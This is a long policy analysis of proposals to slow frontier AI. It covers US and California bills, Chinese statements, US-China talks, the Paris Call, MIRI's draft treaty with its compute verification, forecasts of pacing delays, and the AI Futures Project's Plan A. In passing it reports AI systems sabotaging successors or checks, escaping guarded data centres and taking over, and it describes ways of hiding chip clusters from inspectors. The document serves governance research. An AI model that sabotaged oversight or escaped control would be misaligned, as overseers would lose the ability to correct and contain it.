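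Democrats take control of the House and the Senate in January. One Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the agenda "on day one", and Senator Elissa Slotkin has also called for a pause, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). More moderate Democrats may not agree, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A full pause is therefore unlikely before the next presidential election, but Trump has just signed a safety accord and might accept something weaker.

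### A speed limit in California

California might act before Congress. On 8 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. They support it and advised one of its co-sponsors.

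From April 2027 these companies could use only a set share of their compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. After each change to a model's weights, they would have to wait before using the model to automate AI research. They could still sell access to it and use it for safety work in the meantime. The waiting period is close to the one Amodei wants in law.

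OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a state law could cover most of the leading American AI developers. California could not bring China into an agreement, because American states cannot sign treaties.

### What China has said and done

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards for the training stage could slow development if officials made them strict, but so far the plan doesn't include a limit on the pace of development.

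The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

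The essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders care about more than catching up. A party that wanted its developers to race regardless of the risk would have little reason to tell its own officials that advanced AI might kill them, though it might want to persuade them that the party needs tighter control over AI companies. But the essay is not a policy, and the party gave up nothing by publishing it.

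The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul promises in 2024, and that December seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. These promises, much like the early American ones, were about testing and managing risk. But in 2026 Chinese companies have kept releasing models not far behind the American frontier, including Kimi K3, and no Chinese company was on the published lists of signatories to the Paris Call in November.

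### From Washington to Shenzhen

At a meeting in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also describes a channel for AI incidents. If a swarm of American agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Neither arrangement slows AI development, but officials now have a place to discuss a limit if they want one.

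The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

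The most specific promise has been made only in speech. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. That promise was much narrower, but because it is in writing, each side can cite it to the other.

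### Would China race on regardless?

Many opponents of a slowdown believe it would give China the lead. Their view has some support, since China has not accepted or publicly offered any limit on its developers' pace.

But the United States has not accepted a limit either, and there is no public record of it proposing one to Beijing. Its public statements are better evidence that it would race on regardless than China's are. Trump dropped an order for fear of losing the lead, and the preamble of the one he signed promises to enhance "our global AI dominance". The American measures that most clearly limit AI development are the chip export controls on China, which Washington tightened just before the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei wants them tight enough to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". That is a sensible plan for an American company, but it will not persuade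 Beijing that pacing is a joint project.

The claim that China would keep racing is therefore untested. China's recent statements make it more likely that it would discuss a limit, but they are weak evidence that it would keep to one. The US government could learn more by offering a small reciprocal step, such as a waiting period before companies in either country use new models for AI research. If China refused, Sacks' case would be considerably stronger. Until someone makes an offer, each government can keep treating its guess about the other as fact, which is enough to keep both racing in an assurance game.

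### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have mostly asked for oversight. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute made a more specific proposal for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which would have restrained the pace of development.

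France did not sign that call but produced its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

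The signatories promise to work on common evaluations, share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers also commit to supporting independent testing "where appropriate" and to having a way to shut down models under their control, even during training. This is a small part of the off switch that MIRI wants, but each company decides when to shut down its own models. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The later text adds verification, which the first version left out, to the list of urgent tasks.

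On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The framework could limit the pace of AI development, but only if the United States and China wanted it to, and either can veto any attempt to enforce the limit through the Security Council. A year is quick for the United Nations, but if governments take the full year, Anthropic will have started training its next model about ten months before they finish.

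## Whether compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China would give up pursuing superintelligence based only on the other's promise. Before signing, each would want to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether researchers are working on methods that need fewer of them. The draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team covers all three questions in enough detail that its proposals can be tested.

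### The terms of MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that other countries then join. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which acts only when both agree, and a technical body would run the agreement from day to day. The rules for training depend on the total number of operations:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
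| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban's limit is below the amount of computation used to train models already in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train another or make large changes to existing ones. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

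Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

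Some research would become illegal, including work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored data centres, and the design of better AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

Each country would punish its own offenders. A country that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, sanctions or a demand to hand over hardware. As a last resort, other members could take "protective actions", such as cyberattacks, seizing chips or military strikes on data centres. All members would agree in advance not to retaliate. This is close to the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, except that the parties write down the rules first. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and others could still attack if it then tried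 to build superintelligence.

Under the rules for surprise inspections, the host must open a suspicious site within 24 hours once the Executive Council approves the inspection. But approval requires consensus, which is a serious weakness because China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever demanded one.

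### From operations to chips and days

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and that training uses about half of that capacity, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. At that rate, 16 chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² operations. Reaching the banned level, 10²⁴, takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

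So an owner of 16 chips could easily reach the level that requires approval without anyone noticing, but would need a long time to reach the banned one. Larger clusters get there much faster. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered all clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
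| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, but the treaty text allows only 120 days. A cluster that stays hidden is a bigger problem than one that authorities find late. On the same assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, thirty times the banned amount.

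### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could track all new chips with today's methods, and that governments could stop production if tracking failed. Inspectors would also need access to China's growing chip industry.

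Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

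Some of those chips were probably smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, 1% of the lower figure, could pass the banned level in 12 days. The draft's remedies include sting operations against smugglers and payments to people who hand in their chips. The problem should also shrink over time, since AI chips typically last only a few years and inspectors would track their replacements.

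Satellites can find the biggest clusters without anyone's permission. One of the few tests with published results used a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that smaller clusters are easier to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

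Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. A cluster that draws 100 kilowatts uses about as much power as an ordinary business, and there are millions of those. Foreign inspectors would also need the host country to share its records honestly.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s by disguising its data centres, though they think hiding clusters at the upper end would be difficult. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

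Owners could prove where their declared chips are by having the chips answer signals from trusted servers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that a chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and think it could be working within about a year at fairly low cost. Nobody uses it to enforce export controls yet. The method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. An owner might also report a missing chip as broken, which is a good reason for the draft's rule that a broken chip counts as working until its owner destroys it under supervision.

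Checking compliance would still require on-site inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers had already shipped the real servers, so they showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines work. They also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back particular chips. Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, especially with AI.

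### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a cluster need to know whether it is training a new model or only running existing ones. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore require a data centre to use slow cables, which would let it serve customers but make large training runs impractical. They could also require the operator to declare every job, then rerun some to see whether the results match.

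Researchers are working on ways to automate these checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a new field and lists tamper-proof enclosures for chips, memory components that monitor a chip's activity, and network equipment that records a cluster's traffic. The network equipment has the advantage that neither country has to trust the chips.

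Monitoring built into the chips would be more convenient, but Scher and colleagues think securing it against a capable government will take two to five years. Less secure versions could be ready within months. Until the technology is good enough, the draft requires on-site inspectors, and owners must switch off any chips that the inspectors cannot adequately monitor.

Koopmanschap and Barten think known clusters are a solvable problem because their chips can be switched off. But doing so would deprive many people of AI services they use, so better monitoring would make an agreement easier to accept. In Gan's model, halving the price of monitoring lets two countries cooperate for about a year longer.

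Proving that a cluster runs only existing models may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious such models could do much to help create superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI now accelerates AI research, a data centre that trains nothing could still be running thousands of copies of a model that is good at AI research. Inspectors would then have to know what the models are working on.

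AI companies already scan conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Companies would find it much harder to prove to a foreign government that they scan every conversation. Users or the models might also disguise forbidden work as something harmless.

### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the banned level. If that trend continued, the requirement would fall like this:

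| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 67 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²² | 33 days |

After a little more than four years, the model would fall below the ban's threshold. After seven years, someone could train it in about a month on a set of chips too small to require declaration.

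The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds. Its director could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China accepted it. To keep up with a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would soon be monitoring ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and are certain it is undesirable.

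That is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the model in the example would stay above the limit for 25 years instead of four. A single discovery could still undo much of that delay. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. The normal rate of progress may also be higher now than in 2024, because AI systems have begun to do some of the research.

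### Research that needs few chips

The ban on research is the hardest part of the draft to check. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote it, studied the algorithmic innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100 chips for about half of them. A group could therefore do much of this work on a cluster it would not have to declare. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find all clusters of that size.

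Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, though, and some of the most important innovations help mainly at large scale. Researchers trying to build better frontier models therefore eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to find. If they use a monitored data centre, inspectors can check the training code for unfamiliar methods. This would stop a secret group from applying its discoveries on other people's chips, but not on a large hidden cluster of its own.

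Scher lists 28 methods that could help enforce research limits. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that declare themselves, five target declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Governments could use some right away, such as interviews, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial crimes. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

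Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, so governments would not have to watch many people. Inspectors could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work, and station auditors in their organisations, like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit. Most researchers would probably obey the law anyway. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this speculative.

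Such a reduction would help much less if the remaining researchers worked for a government. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that even a huge project can stay secret for years. Whistleblowers would also face far more danger in an authoritarian state than in a company that had broken the law.

Compliance becomes harder to check once AI systems can do AI research. A secret project currently needs both chips and human experts, and investigators can look for either. It would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without violating anyone's privacy, but only on clusters they know about. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult challenge. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if governments reached it before AI could do most of the research, and by late 2026 they may not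 have much time left.

Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden research from permitted safety research. Safety researchers train and modify models too, and it is hard to know in advance whether a discovery will also make models more capable. One of Scher's methods is to have researchers register their plans before they start. Another is to have AI systems review all the code at high-risk organisations and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Governments would then be relying on AI to enforce a treaty they signed because they could not trust advanced AI. Researchers might trick the reviewing system, or the system might sabotage the check.

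### Training spread over many sites

A developer that could not hide one large cluster might link many small ones. Under the draft, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, so splitting them up would not make them legal, but it could make them harder to find. If slow connections between sites did not slow training, 100 sites with 15 H100s each could reach the banned level in about eight days.

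Connections between distant sites slow training down, so the draft bans research on overcoming this. The ban might delay better methods, but developers would keep the ones they already know. Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the trends that will make enforcement harder. A government with 100 secret sites would also need more staff and more network traffic than one with a single site, which would raise its risk of discovery. Training across many sites may suit a state better than a small group of enthusiasts.

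### What inspections would reveal

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals often reject inspections because of what else the inspectors might learn. This problem is severe in the draft. Its register would list the location and contents of every significant AI cluster, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both the US and Chinese governments. Because the draft also permits attacks on clusters, a government could use the register as a list of targets.

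Scher and colleagues accept some of this vulnerability on purpose. They want chips in a limited number of known places partly because that makes the chips easier to disable if a country cheats. A register would add much more information about small military clusters than about the largest data centres, which satellites and news reports already reveal.

Some proposed safeguards are meant to limit the damage inspections could do. Inspectors could not take data away from a training facility, and a country would have to approve the people who carry out surprise inspections on its territory. Sensitive sites could rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. But an intelligence agency's data centre is a natural place to hide a forbidden project, so lighter checks there would leave a gap where the other side was most suspicious. Iraq's presidential palaces caused the same difficulty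 for inspectors in the 1990s.

### Which limits governments could check now

Chinese and Western researchers considered these problems together in a paper from the Safe AI Forum. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries can accept will take more research and testing. The readiness of the main methods is roughly as follows:

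| What needs checking | Possible now | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Inspectors at the few factories that make them | A complete international register |
| Location of declared chips | Sales records and visits | Signal-delay checks, about a year away |
| Use of declared chips | Inspectors on site, or switching chips off | Secure monitoring inside chips, two to five years away |
| Hidden clusters | Satellites and spies, mostly for 10,000 H100s or more | Reliable detection of smaller clusters, which may be impossible |
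| Forbidden research | Informants, interviews and intelligence | Trustworthy automatic review of code and conversations |

How much this matters depends on where governments set the limit. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Aguirre's would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would take 28 hours to reach MIRI's limit and more than three years to reach Aguirre's.

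Governments could therefore enforce a high cap fairly well with existing methods. But a cap of 10²⁷ would let developers train models far more capable than anything MIRI considers safe, and it would weaken quickly. After three more years of algorithmic progress at the 2024 rate, the same hidden cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁷ model in about six weeks. Keeping developers to weak systems would require a much lower cap, and to enforce it, governments would have to find clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

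Scher and colleagues outline one path in which the United States and China first tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs, then test ways of monitoring chips before they agree on strict limits. Neither country would have to slow down during those early steps, and each would learn how much the other is willing to reveal.

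## How much time a slowdown would buy, and how it would end

Even a perfectly enforced limit would achieve little if it delayed dangerous AI by only a few weeks. Forecasters estimate the delay by running a model of AI progress with and without the limit and comparing the dates at which AI reaches some milestone. Most of the recent estimates come from a single model built by the AI Futures Project.

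In this model, companies improve AI by using chips for training and experiments, and by running AI systems that do research. Better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI, so progress accelerates, though a shortage of chips holds it back. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so each forecaster chooses values that seem likely. The main milestones are:

- Automated Coder: a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI.
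- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI beats the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks and could do nearly all white-collar work.

How much time a slowdown would buy depends heavily on the starting point. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues had just seen a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

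### Why a six-week delay buys three days

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a model to estimate what Anthropic's recent measures and Amodei's proposed waiting period would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
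|---|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
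| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Delaying the training run by six weeks slows progress so little because Anthropic's researchers can use that time to improve their methods for the later run. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the resulting delay is slightly too low, but even twice that estimate would be less than a week.

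A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to every new model. Each wait postpones some of the research needed for the next model, so the delays add up and later milestones slip further than earlier ones. But researchers keep working during a wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays their work by much less than its full length.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to a delay of 84 days if all research stopped during each one. The model's figure of 37 days is less than half of that.

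These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they don't confirm one another because they all come from the same model. Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A company that could exempt minor updates would lose less time.

A model with different assumptions can give much longer delays. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months. AI would then take two and a half years to go from one-day to 32-day tasks, or five years if compute grew half as fast.

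This model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly without more chips. If such an explosion is possible, limiting compute growth buys less time than the model implies. The METR estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research, so the longer delays are probably too optimistic for a slowdown that begins now.

### Four ways to slow down American companies

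Longer delays require stricter rules. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compared four rules that the American government could impose without China's agreement.

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Shares of compute | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes before AI is very capable |
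| Older models only | AI research may use only models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Cap on risk | Each company may add less than 1% existential risk a month | Risk assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure |

The project suggested starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then moving to either of the next two rules and eventually to the cap on risk.

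The second rule requires companies to publish their safety research because regulators could not easily tell it apart from capabilities research. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some exceptions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

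The nine-month rule is a much stronger version of Amodei's waiting period. It slows progress most when AI contributes most to research, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion is near would expect it to cause little delay. The public would also get to use each model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

A cap on risk is the most flexible of the four. If a company caught its models trying to sabotage their successors, it could withdraw those models instead of slowing down everything else. It could also switch to a safer but less efficient design and get credit for that under the cap.

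In the project's example, AI at full speed would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project guesses that a cap could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each could add an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

The project made up these percentages for the example, using its own judgement, and describes itself as highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The total risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each add 1% a month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so regulators would have to tighten the limit as they slowed the companies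 down.

A 40% risk is still extremely high. The project compares its monthly limit with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. It accepts a much higher risk because it does not think the United States can do better alone. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. Rules in the United States alone can therefore provide about a year of extra time.

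IFP, a think tank, proposes pacing that would start only if a danger appeared. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to move compute from that research to serving customers or to safety work. Sceptics would find this easier to accept, but it relies on regulators noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed. The AI Futures Project's team was divided in the summer over whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. By December, Lifland had written that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China.

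### Plan A, step by step

The international deal that the AI Futures Project wants is the subject of *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its authors imagine an American government that makes good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests as they normally would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how it would work:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race. China agrees partly because it is losing.
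2. Both countries declare their chips and take joint control of the supply of new ones. They find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit.
3. Companies publish all their AI research but keep their model weights private. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models, mainly by using more chips. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together.
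5. Around 2035 they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AI systems then work on alignment in guarded data centres.
6. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give them control over such things as nuclear weapons, and work on superintelligence begins.

In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by about ten years.

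Plan A would go beyond weak systems and build an AI as able as the best human scientists. Such an AI could do catastrophic harm if it escaped, and the plan relies mainly on close guarding to prevent this. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Other AI systems would monitor everything it did and report suspicious behaviour to people. Plan A accepts this danger so that the AI can do most of the alignment research, which Yudkowsky's weak and safe systems could not do.

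They also think a longer wait would be dangerous, partly because treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to build superintelligence in secret after somewhat more than a decade.

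That last estimate depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million, roughly 5% of the world's total, to stay missing. A government that had hidden that share of its own chips might need less time.

### Objections to the plan

Many critics think the governments would never agree to the plan. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. According to this critique, the plan's authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

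The authors reply that they are recommending the plan, not predicting it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo as saying it is good to recommend what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, thinks a partial or badly executed version would still help, because verification and openness would be useful on their own. This is a fair answer to the charge of naivety, but it doesn't make the deal more likely.

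Richard Ngo, who helped improve drafts of the plan, makes a related complaint. He calls the plan selectively optimistic and says readers can't easily tell which events are realistic and which are merely hopes. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, has pointed to a supplement that separates the two.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the alignment research would succeed. He argues that people working with AI systems would probably converge on wrong answers. He adds that there might be no safe way to build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept this after years of investment. But he does not think attempting the plan would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely. The authors say a complete shutdown, which they call "Plan S", might even be better than their own plan, but they expect it to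 be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

Another objection concerns step 3. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers can publish freely, someone will probably find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres pointless. The reader wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell one another.

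Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another commenter also argued against secrecy, saying that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. Openness lets everyone see the danger coming, but it also gives the discovery to everyone who might misuse it. It is hard to say which policy is safer without knowing whether such an algorithm exists.

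### One year or many

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period in the November essay would add less time than that. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 120 days. If longer waits also caused delays about twice their length, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months after each new model.

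The AI Futures Project thinks even a year or two would be far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also believes that good choices can make the risks "very small", but he says little about international coordination in his essay.

Part of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept. A year of delay could halve a large risk and still leave a large one. Lifland wants developers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence before they build it. Amodei puts more weight on the danger that authoritarian states will build it first, so each extra year of waiting seems riskier to him.

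They also disagree about how quickly safety research could progress. Amodei thinks current models provide rich evidence, so researchers could learn a lot quickly. Companies also hope that AI will speed up the work. Even with that help, Lifland did not think a solution was a year or two away. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, one year would produce ten years' progress, but AI would probably speed up work on capabilities too, unless someone restricted it.

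Others would wait until the problem is solved, however long that takes. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. One contributor to Plan A would prefer to buy more than 25 years.

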